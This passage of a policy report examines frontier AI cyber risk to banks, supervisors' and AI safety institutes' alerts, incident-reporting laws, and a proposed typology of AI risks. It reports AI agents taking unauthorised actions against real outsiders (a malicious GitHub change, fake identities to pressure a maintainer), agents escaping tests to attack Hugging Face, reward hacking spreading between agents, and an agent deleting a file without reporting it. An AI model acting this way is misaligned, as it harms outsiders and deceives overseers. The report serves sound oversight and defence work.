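The ESRB's formal warning also omits caveats that appear in its note. In the note, the ESRB writes that frontier models "are reported to be" highly capable at cyberattack and able to carry out fully automated attacks. It explains in a footnote that "fully automated" means people can build the AI into a sequence of tools that then runs without them, not that the AI runs the whole attack on its own. In another footnote, it acknowledges that data on real-world use are limited, although the evidence is broadly consistent.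 In the warning, it writes that the models "are" highly capable and includes neither footnote. The warning is the version published in the Official Journal and the one the ECB cited to chief executives.

### What the simulated attack shows about banks

UK AISI's results are better evidence of a trend than a developer's own announcement because UK AISI gives every model the same task and has no product to sell. The trend matters to banks because criminals who could not themselves carry out an attack that takes an expert 20 hours may soon be able to buy one.

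The success rates are imprecise because each model made only ten attempts. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 31 to 83 per cent for a result of 6 in 10, and about 11 to 60 per cent for 3 in 10. These ranges overlap too much to show whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at this task. The test does show that both could finish it, which is the important point for a bank.

The test also says little about how well a particular bank's defences would hold. If every step has the same chance of success p and the steps are independent, the chance of completing all 32 is

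chance of a complete attack = p³²

A model that finishes 60 per cent of the time must succeed at about 98.4 per cent of steps. If a bank's defences lowered the success rate per step to 95 per cent, the chance of a complete attack would fall to 19 per cent, and at 90 per cent it would be about 3 per cent. Modest obstacles at every stage therefore help a great deal, which supports the supervisors' advice to divide networks into sections. These figures assume that steps are independent. In reality, an attacker may get past every obstacle but one, or may retry a failed step until it works.

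Attackers can also try again from the beginning. With a 3.4 per cent chance of success each time, 20 attempts would give them an even chance of succeeding at least once. But each failure gives the bank an opportunity to notice them. UK AISI's measure counts steps completed and text processed. It doesn't estimate how often a security team would have caught the intruder first, which could be the most important figure for a bank with good monitoring.

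An attack on a simulated company network also does not measure the danger that worried the supervisors most, a flood of newly discovered flaws in the software that banks share. Evidence for that danger came largely from Anthropic, which said that Mythos could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Bloomberg noted that none of Anthropic's published examples specifically concerned a financial institution, though in one the model got a web browser to let a hacker's site read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

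Capability tests also do not show who will attack a bank. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still restricting their strongest cyber models to selected users. The ESRB thought it likely that criminals would eventually get comparable models through leaks, theft, independent development or open release, but it gave no date. Banks have to prepare without knowing when this will happen, and UK AISI's results can only suggest how serious the threat would be afterwards.

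### What banks have done since

The ECB has the best follow-up so far. On 9 November it told euro-area finance ministers that it was assessing banks' plans to find areas for improvement and would share good practices with the industry (ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026)). Buch said the same on 7 December, according to EconoTimes. The ECB has not yet published any results, including how many banks met the deadline, what they promised to do or how much they will spend.

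The figure that attracted most attention in November came from a different exercise, the annual review in which the ECB scores every bank it supervises. Walker (2026) reported in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* that the latest review found deficiencies at 92 per cent of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters poor scores. On 19 November the ECB had made operational resilience one of its supervisory priorities (ECB, 2026).

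The July letter cannot have caused the 92 per cent figure, because the banks' plans were due less than three weeks before the ECB announced the outcome of its review, which left far too little time to change their systems. The figure describes roughly where banks stood when the ECB asked them to improve. It explains why the ECB was worried and why it told banks to deal with old findings as well as new threats. It is less useful for deciding which banks to worry about, since almost all of them have some weakness.

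Comparing the figure with next year's will not isolate the letter's effect either, since banks would have spent more on cyber defence anyway after the news about Mythos. The ECB could learn more by recording how long each bank took to install critical patches before July and comparing that with the time a year later.

Banks themselves have announced little. On 4 December EconoTimes reported that HSBC had paused non-mandatory system changes so that its technology teams could concentrate on cybersecurity. Supervisors wanted this kind of reallocation, and it probably had some downside for the bank. But HSBC acted two days after the US National Security Agency's warning about encryption, and EconoTimes mentions both AI and cryptographic threats, so the supervisors' 2026 letters were at most part of the reason.

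The encryption warning also made part of the ECB's letter outdated. In July, Buch had written that banks had to start moving to post-quantum cryptography immediately, though the move might take longer than the other work, and she had promised a separate letter on the subject. She was concerned about quantum computers, but five months later AI companies reported encryption weaknesses that attackers may be able to exploit without one.

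Australia's financial regulators, APRA and ASIC, met with the industry and published what they had heard in August. *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) describes frontier AI as a "real and present risk" to the country's financial system and repeats that firms must act now. It came with a checklist for boards and executives. In its press release, APRA said it was encouraged that more advanced firms were willing to share what they had learned with less prepared ones. Willingness expressed in a meeting with a supervisor is weak evidence that firms will share, but small firms can use the checklist without waiting for larger competitors to help.

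### Unequal access and absent developers

Most of these texts recommend that banks use AI to defend themselves. OSFI warned that firms that do not could face a widening gap between their defences and the attacks. But the best defensive tools were the restricted models, which banks had no right to use, though Anthropic's first partners included JPMorgan. According to the ESRB, access went mostly to US institutions at first and then to a few other countries, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI initially offered its model to anyone in the EU. When they later included European institutions, some member states were still left out.

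In June the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models, and Anthropic suspended access for all customers. The ESRB wrote its note during the suspension. According to a later analysis in Lawfare, the models became available again on 1 July, so the note was out of date on this point almost immediately. Its wider conclusion still holds, because a bank that builds its defences on a foreign model can lose them if another government restricts access to it.

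The ESRB therefore warned about inequalities between countries, between attackers and defenders, and between large and small institutions. Small banks are at a disadvantage because many costs of defence are fixed, so a security tool licence or a specialist's salary takes up a far larger share of their budgets. The ESRB asked for measures to give the EU and its member states timely access to new models, but the financial authorities it was addressing cannot grant that access.

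Cyber Daily's *APRA instructs major lenders to share cyber insights* (2026) reported in June that the Australian regulator APRA had asked big lenders to share tools and insights with smaller rivals after foreign restrictions cut off access to models such as Mythos. The article attributes the request to APRA's letter of 30 April, but that letter predates the restrictions and does not contain the request, so APRA probably made it later. ASIC's May letter gave perhaps the most practical advice, which the law firm Ashurst summarises as not waiting for advanced AI tools before strengthening defences. Accurate inventories, prompt patching and strict login checks do not require a frontier model.

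The warnings also leave out the companies that build the models. They went to banks and insurers, the likely victims, and to the authorities that supervise them. A financial supervisor has no power over an AI laboratory. It can ask a bank to patch within a day, but it cannot ask Anthropic to delay a release, test a model further or tell software makers about flaws before anyone else can use the model. APRA came closest to the developers by including "AI supplier engagement" in its plans for 2026.

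Yet the developers' decisions probably did more to protect banks that spring than any of the letters. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave selected companies time to repair their software. Hassett presented this as part of the government's response, saying Anthropic had agreed to hold back the release until officials "have figured everything out". The published warnings contain no such arrangement, and the next developer with a comparable model could decide differently.

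The ESRB acknowledged this gap. It wrote that no fully effective way of reducing the risk exists yet, and that one would need AI developers, software makers and the volunteers who maintain open-source code to work with banks and authorities. For developers, it pointed to the EU's AI Act, which covers general-purpose models placed on the EU market wherever their developer is based, and imposes further duties on those that pose systemic risk. The ESRB suggested that the way authorities interpret and enforce the Act could address some of its concerns. But the European Commission, not financial supervisors, enforces those duties, and it did not issue these warnings.

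## What AI safety institutes have and lack as issuers of alerts

AI safety institutes work with the developers that financial supervisors could not reach in 2026. Whether they could issue useful alerts depends on what information they receive and whether anyone has a reason to act on what they publish.

### What the institutes already publish

UK AISI's publications page lists about forty entries for the first ten months of 2026, mostly research results, testing tools and partnerships. Its broadest publication is still the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on tests of more than 30 AI systems. The institute found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. It also found that non-experts who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If a tenth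 of the internet-only group had succeeded, this would mean that about a third of the group with the model did.

A seller of laboratory supplies would want to know the findings in UK AISI's inaugural report, but would not learn from them what to look for in a suspicious order. The institute set out to show trends and wrote that it did not intend to forecast or to compare models or developers, so a company choosing between two models can't use the report to find out which has the weaker safeguards. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the report is not an assessment of real-world risks either. Developers get more information because the institute shares its findings with them directly.

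The institutes do name models in shorter publications. On 23 July 2026 the British and American institutes (UK AISI and CAISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 a week earlier and planned to publish its weights, the numbers needed to run the model independently, by 27 July. On "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. In a separate test on 41 browser flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the strongest models achieved on about 20.

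Kimi K3 was therefore well behind the frontier, but the assessment also contains findings that could support an alert. The model completed the simulated attack in 1 of 10 attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. They added that the simulation has no active defenders, and one success in ten is compatible with a true rate between about 2 and 40 per cent.

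They did not advise anyone on how to respond. An alert based on the same results could have warned small firms that within four days anyone might be able to download such a model, and asked them to divide their networks and check who had access. Financial supervisors were giving banks much the same advice that month.

UK AISI estimated that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model can therefore give potential victims some warning before criminals can download a comparable open-weight model. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025, so the warning time is getting shorter.

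Cybersecurity agencies are more used to giving instructions than AI safety institutes are. On 1 May 2026 six of them, from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, published joint guidance on AI agents, advising organisations to start with low-risk tasks and limit what an agent can access. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, reviews the science and endorses no particular policy.

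The nearest thing to a supervisory letter to developers is *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which Britain's AISI published on 12 October. It sets out the practices AISI thinks developers most urgently need, partly because risks now appear while a model is still in development. AISI wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hoped that agreed practice could later inform formal standards. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the post as technical guidance for gaps in the training and evaluation of models. FATF moved from a study to guidance to a standard on virtual currencies in about four years, but its members had already agreed to turn its standards into law.

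### What reaches AI authorities

FinCEN works from firms' reports, but the institutes rely mostly on their own tests. These tests show what a model does when researchers probe it but provide little evidence of how customers or criminals use it. The institutes test under voluntary agreements, and UK AISI lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft among its partners.

Reports of real incidents come through other channels. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the minister for AI about the case. No UK law required OpenAI to report the incident to UK AISI.

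The EU, California and New York have passed reporting laws, which resemble the banks' duty only in outline.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Recipient and deadline | Status in December 2026 | Published summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Bank Secrecy Act | Financial firms | Suspicion of a crime | FinCEN, normally within 30 days | In force | FinCEN must regularly publish patterns and trends |
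| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | A serious incident | The European Commission's AI Office, without undue delay | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Not required |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 | Yearly, anonymised and aggregated, from 2027 |
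| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A safety incident | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yearly report by the office |

A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the EU law sets firmer deadlines, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other harms. The state laws are less secure because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

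The reporting triggers matter more than the deadlines. A bank must report when it merely suspects a crime. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control over a model, or the theft of its weights, only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could plausibly have argued that the Hugging Face attack met none of these conditions. The EU code includes serious cybersecurity breaches, so it would probably cover a similar attack by a model on the EU market.

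Banks' reports are useful to FinCEN's analysts largely because they describe cases that have not yet done much damage, or that a single bank could not recognise as part of a pattern. A law that requires reports only of deaths and disasters will produce very few, and they will come too late to give a useful warning. After the agent escapes of 2026, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called voluntary company reports insufficient and asked for mandatory reporting, with power to investigate serious cases.

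If the reporting trigger were widened, defensive filing would be less of a risk than it is in banking. There are only a dozen or so frontier developers, so a small team could read all the reports even if each developer reported every near miss. But with so few developers, an "anonymised" account of an unusual incident may identify the company to anyone in the industry. California's yearly summary could therefore be too vague to help or too specific to be anonymous.

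For the purpose of writing alerts, the reports also go to the wrong agencies. In California they go to an emergency office, and in New York to the department that supervises banks and insurers. Only the EU's AI Office both receives incident reports and takes part in the institutes' network. UK AISI and CAISI would depend on these bodies, or on the companies, for this information.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

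Employees often know about a problem before it becomes a reportable incident. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

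The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

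Outsiders can't settle which account is right without seeing what the researchers sent. A company may have a legitimate reason to control sensitive material, even when the recipient is an evaluator it works with. But whichever account is right, a researcher who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute involving an outside evaluator will probably consult a lawyer before answering the evaluator's next question, or not answer at all.

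Bank staff have clearer rules, since US law tells them which office to inform about a suspicion and protects the bank from being sued for doing so. SB 53 protects employees who manage the gravest risks when they report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not mention private evaluators such as METR, which do much of the outside testing. An institute that wants such reports could publish a contact point for developers' staff, but it could not promise them legal protection. British MPs have listed weak protection for whistleblowers among the gaps in the UK's rules.

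### Access that others can withdraw

UK AISI meets few of the conditions, drawn from banking, under which firms follow non-binding texts. It has no examiners, it cannot grant or refuse licences, and Britain places no general duty on developers that an alert could spell out in detail. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider the institute highly effective but point out that it has no legal power to compel access and relies on developers' goodwill.

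That goodwill proved fragile in the autumn. On 9 September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers so that it could first make sure US systems were secure, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026, citing the Telegraph) reported that it dropped the request on about 11 October, after 17 days. An institute can lose its evidence because of a decision in another country, even when developers are willing to cooperate.

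UK AISI has been willing to criticise developers, though an institute in its position might be expected to avoid doing so. On 28 September, while the White House request was in force, it published a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The attacks were simulated, and an alert telling customers to restrict the model would have been a harsher test of the relationship.

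MPs and ministers disagree about the remedy. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, states that the institute "is not a regulator" and identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and any power to halt a release. The committee noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that frontier development is concentrated in the US and China, so a British law might only cut the UK off from foreign models.

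Reynolds has a point, since the UK is a small market for these companies and they could release elsewhere first. But the UK had passed no such law by September and still lost early access. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Its position will remain delicate, with or without new powers, as long as the models are American.

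The EU has the best foundations for soft law aimed at developers. The AI Act imposes a general duty on developers whose models pose systemic risk, the code of practice fills in the details, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This framework would back an alert from the AI Office, much as the Bank Secrecy Act backs a FinCEN alert.

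California law gives the institutes' guidance more limited support. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain how they take account of national and international standards and of best practice agreed by the industry. A developer there could not easily ignore guidance that the institutes and its competitors had agreed on. Before such laws, companies wrote these frameworks only because they had promised to. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twenty companies had made that promise by December 2025, but only twelve had published a policy.

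Institutes can also address the developers' customers, who have supervisors of their own. When OSFI and the ESRB cited UK AISI's tests in 2026, banks had reason to care about the results, even though the institute has no power over them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI help define how firms should test models for use in critical infrastructure, and that the national accreditation body certify firms that meet the requirements. A supplier that wanted to sell to a power company would then have a commercial reason to read the institute's publications. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that this would take a political decision to widen UK AISI's remit.

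### Has hard power overtaken soft law?

The US government went further than any alert on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an order on AI security, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order directs agencies to protect federal systems against AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on AI security. Its best-known provision is a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release.

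Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, until 1 July. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, saw this as further evidence that the US needs a more stable regulatory system. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to users the government had vetted. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, quotes OpenAI's objection that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". RANE thinks such limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

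Think tanks with very different politics have concluded that the US now licenses frontier models in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a de facto regime of involuntary preapproval and cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that officials finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it, and calls it voluntary in name only.

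Legally, however, the order creates no mandatory licence, and a commentary in Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully create one without authority from a statute. It argues that courts would quickly block an attempt. A developer could in principle release a model without waiting, but after 12 June it had to take the Commerce Department's export powers into account, regardless of the order's terms. "Licensing" is therefore a fair description of what developers of the strongest models face, even though no statute provides for it.

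In this respect the framework is itself soft law. Developers comply with it for the same reason banks comply with a supervisory letter: the body behind it has shown that it can take other measures. The fault that critics find in guidance generally is worse here because the text is secret, whereas a bank can at least read the guidance it feels obliged to follow. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish from public sources which models the framework covers, who may see it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Other developers and their customers can't learn anything from a secret text about the danger that prompted it.

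Export controls are better than alerts at keeping a particular American model from foreign users, but they can't stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3, because the US doesn't control a Chinese company's releases. Once the weights are public, the people who can still reduce the harm are mostly the potential victims, who need to know what to expect and what to repair. The administration also kept using softer methods. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Trump announced a voluntary safety pact on 30 September after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. He also renamed AI "Super Intelligence", and UK AISI's October post calls its American partner the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

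### The institutes' network and a FATF for AI

The institutes' network could do some of what FATF does. Its members already agree on methods. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first best-practice guidance, completed in July, which covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, and get a model to perform at its best so that the test does not understate its abilities. The guidance is written for independent evaluators, whereas FATF addresses its Recommendations to governments.

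Other papers that members published with it are closer to what an alert needs. The French institute advises evaluators with limited time to begin by asking what decision a test will inform, who will make it, and which results would change it. The assessment of Kimi K3, published the same day, would have been better if it had identified who would make the decision. Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about methods while withholding material such as biological test questions and techniques for defeating safeguards, much like the division between public and restricted red flags.

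The network could pool incidents at private annual meetings, as FATF's experts began doing with police cases in 1989, but it lacks the rest of FATF's system. Its members are technical bodies that can't commit their governments to pass laws, so peer reviewers would have no agreed standard to apply. China, which joined FATF in 2007, is not a member, although its companies make the leading open-weight models. The US also asked its own developers to keep models from the British institute, which coordinates the network. Countries that will not reliably share a model are unlikely to let each other's officials inspect their laboratories.

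*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) instead proposes a new body, an International AI Organization modelled partly on FATF and partly on the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. It would certify countries, rather than companies, for meeting international standards of oversight. Member states would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. As with FATF's lists, economic pressure would push governments to regulate. A small organisation could run the scheme because each country would supervise its own developers.

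FATF's experience suggests the plan would be hard to enforce. Grey-listing hurts developing and trade-dependent economies most, but the leading frontier developers are in the US and China, which are far harder to threaten. Nobody expects FATF to grey-list the US, despite the country's poor ratings on company ownership. A country could also pass the required law and enforce it weakly, as many have with FATF's rules, and outsiders would find it difficult to detect AI in an imported product. The chip controls are more credible because a few companies make the most advanced chips, but the countries that host those companies would have the final say over the controls.

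The Commons business committee prefers a treaty and has asked for evidence on how the UK could help secure a global convention on AI safety and security during its G20 presidency in 2027. If enough governments ratified it, a convention could create a binding duty that alerts could cite. Sharing incident reports would need less agreement and could start sooner, but few of the network's members have a legal right to receive them.

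## A worked typology for frontier AI risks

An institute can write its first typology entry without a legal right to developers' reports. In July 2026 UK AISI had a serious incident of its own, when AI agents it was testing acted against real people and organisations. The account it published on 4 August is detailed enough to turn into an entry.

A useful entry would have seven parts: the behaviour, the conditions in which it arises, the observable signs, innocent explanations for those signs, what to log, whom to tell, and a review date. FinCEN's deepfake alert covers the behaviour, the signs and whom to tell. It has no review date, and it mostly leaves banks to work out why an honest customer might show the same signs.

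NIST has already named one type of agent cheating "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a test with information it would not have in the realistic setting the test imitates. People checked each successful cheat that NIST counted, though NIST's software may have missed others. The two entries below are illustrations based on published findings, not official texts.

### Agents that act against outsiders

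UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two simulated networks, on which seven models attempted 122 runs. To find out the most the models could do, the institute gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to an open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. They stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

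The agent had also created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the change. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm. The institute is not sure when the agent understood that its targets were real.

Staff then reviewed every run and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none. Mythos 5's nine runs are not independent cases, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

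FATF did not say which of its AI scenarios came from real cases, so the last column of this entry separates what the institute reported from what an author would have to add.

| Part | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | An agent working on a test takes unauthorised action against people or organisations outside it, and may deceive them | Reported |
| Conditions | A very hard or impossible task, open internet access, developers' filters switched off, no instruction to leave outsiders alone, no live monitoring | Reported, but in some affected runs the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly |
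| Signs | Traffic to unexpected destinations, especially through an anonymity network; new accounts on outside services; messages or code changes sent to strangers; public notes to other agents | Reported. The traffic raised the alarm, and staff found the rest afterwards |
| Innocent explanations | The agent is downloading a tool; the task permits contact with that service; a researcher is using the same machine | Added, though the institute did allow internet access so that agents could fetch tools |
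| What to log | Every action and network destination, the exact prompt, the model version and the filters in force, stored where the agent cannot edit them | Added |
| Whom to tell | The security team at once; then affected sites, anyone the agent contacted and the developer; then other evaluators | Mostly reported. The institute told GitHub before it published and is investigating with both developers |
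| Review date | 4 November 2026, or the next major model from either developer if sooner | Added |

The review would have come early, because three of the institute's publications would each have changed at least one row. The institute published its test of GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on 28 September. According to the AISI blog, it then published an update on its security changes on 1 October and an analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did on 23 October.

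The conditions are probably the most useful part, because UK AISI had already seen two of them together. On 21 July, four days before the first unauthorised action, it published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which describes a cyber test that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's test systems, and set off a security alert. The institute strengthened those systems. An entry on that case would also have listed the broken task and the open internet connection as things to check before the next test. That might not have been enough, since the institute admits that it was too slow to revisit its internet access policy as models improved.

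The same conditions occurred elsewhere. Anthropic identified four incidents in cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. The usual cyber safeguards were off here too. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day as UK AISI.

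An entry's label can also affect which safeguards an evaluator checks. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, counts the UK case among three in which agents evaded containment. But staff had given UK AISI's agents the internet connection, so the agents did not break out of anything. An evaluator who filed the case under "escapes" might check whether agents can break out of the test environment and leave the connection open.

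The institute has since said it will justify internet access case by case, monitor runs as they happen and check that tasks are solvable. It also asked METR, the non-profit evaluator, for an independent review. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of the National Cyber Security Centre, warned that detection after the fact would not be enough, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. An evaluator could use the signs in the table to stop a run automatically, but only if innocent explanations for them are rare enough.

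### Cheating that spreads between agents

The second entry draws on Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. "Reward hacking" means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code aimed at particular test inputs, and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not finish the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore almost always cheated.

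Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of each other's work, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

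Catching a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, and 82 per cent cheated when it showed that the cheat had been accepted.

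Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let each agent see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three more rounds, but warnings from honest agents held it to 12 per cent. All 3,055 agents in these networks followed the rule on their second problem, so cheating does not always carry over to new work.

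A short entry based on these results might read as follows:

- Behaviour: agents in a team copy a forbidden shortcut from one another.
- Conditions: a shared record of work, an automatic check that a cheat can pass, and a task that honest agents keep failing.
- Signs: code that names particular test inputs, and a sudden rise in passes on one test after a single success.
- Innocent explanations: someone has repaired the test, or a teammate has found a correct solution that others are reusing.
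- What to log: which agents saw which submissions, how the system had labelled them, and any warnings.
- Whom to tell: whoever maintains the test, and anyone relying on work the system has already accepted.
- Review date: the next change of model.

Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which would remove one of the conditions. An institute should still be cautious about applying the entry to every model. The first 14 experiments used a single OpenAI model, all the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

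A real case suggests the behaviour isn't confined to programming puzzles. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the attack on Hugging Face in July. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated found a way to use a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them joined the attack. These agents coordinated on purpose rather than just copying a neighbour, so the case would need its own list of signs.

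### One flag, several models

A firm that used such an entry would want to know how many of its flagged runs were real cheating. As with banks looking for forged documents, that depends on the base rate, which varies enormously between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan on 1 December 2026, covers how often 20 models cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that each model runs through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

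OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. Suppose, using invented rates, that a flag catches 80 per cent of cheating runs and wrongly marks 5 per cent of honest ones. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 runs of each model.

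| Model | Cheating runs | Caught by the flag | Honest runs flagged | Share of flagged runs that are cheating | Cheating runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | 6 | 50 | 11% | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41 | 33 | 48 | 41% | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 80 | 64 | 46 | 58% | 16 |
| Grok 4.7 | 509 | 407 | 25 | 94% | 102 |

A shared list would give the users of all four models the same flag, but they should respond to it differently. A firm running Astra would be wrong to reject flagged work automatically, since about nine in ten flagged runs are honest. If an institute required a report for each one, the result would resemble defensive filing, with most reports concerning honest work. A firm running Grok can reject flagged work with little risk of rejecting honest work. Its bigger problem is that about 18 per cent of unflagged runs are also cheating, so it would need to check everything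 or use a different model.

An institute could deal with this by publishing a rate for each model beside each flag, but the rate depends heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in none of Vaid's 84 cases with an accepted cheat in view and in 4.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a preliminary post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the model cheated about 30 per cent of the time on a separate set of tests designed to tempt agents. With the same invented flag, 41 per cent of flagged runs would be real cheating at Gray Swan's rate and 87 per cent at peralice's.

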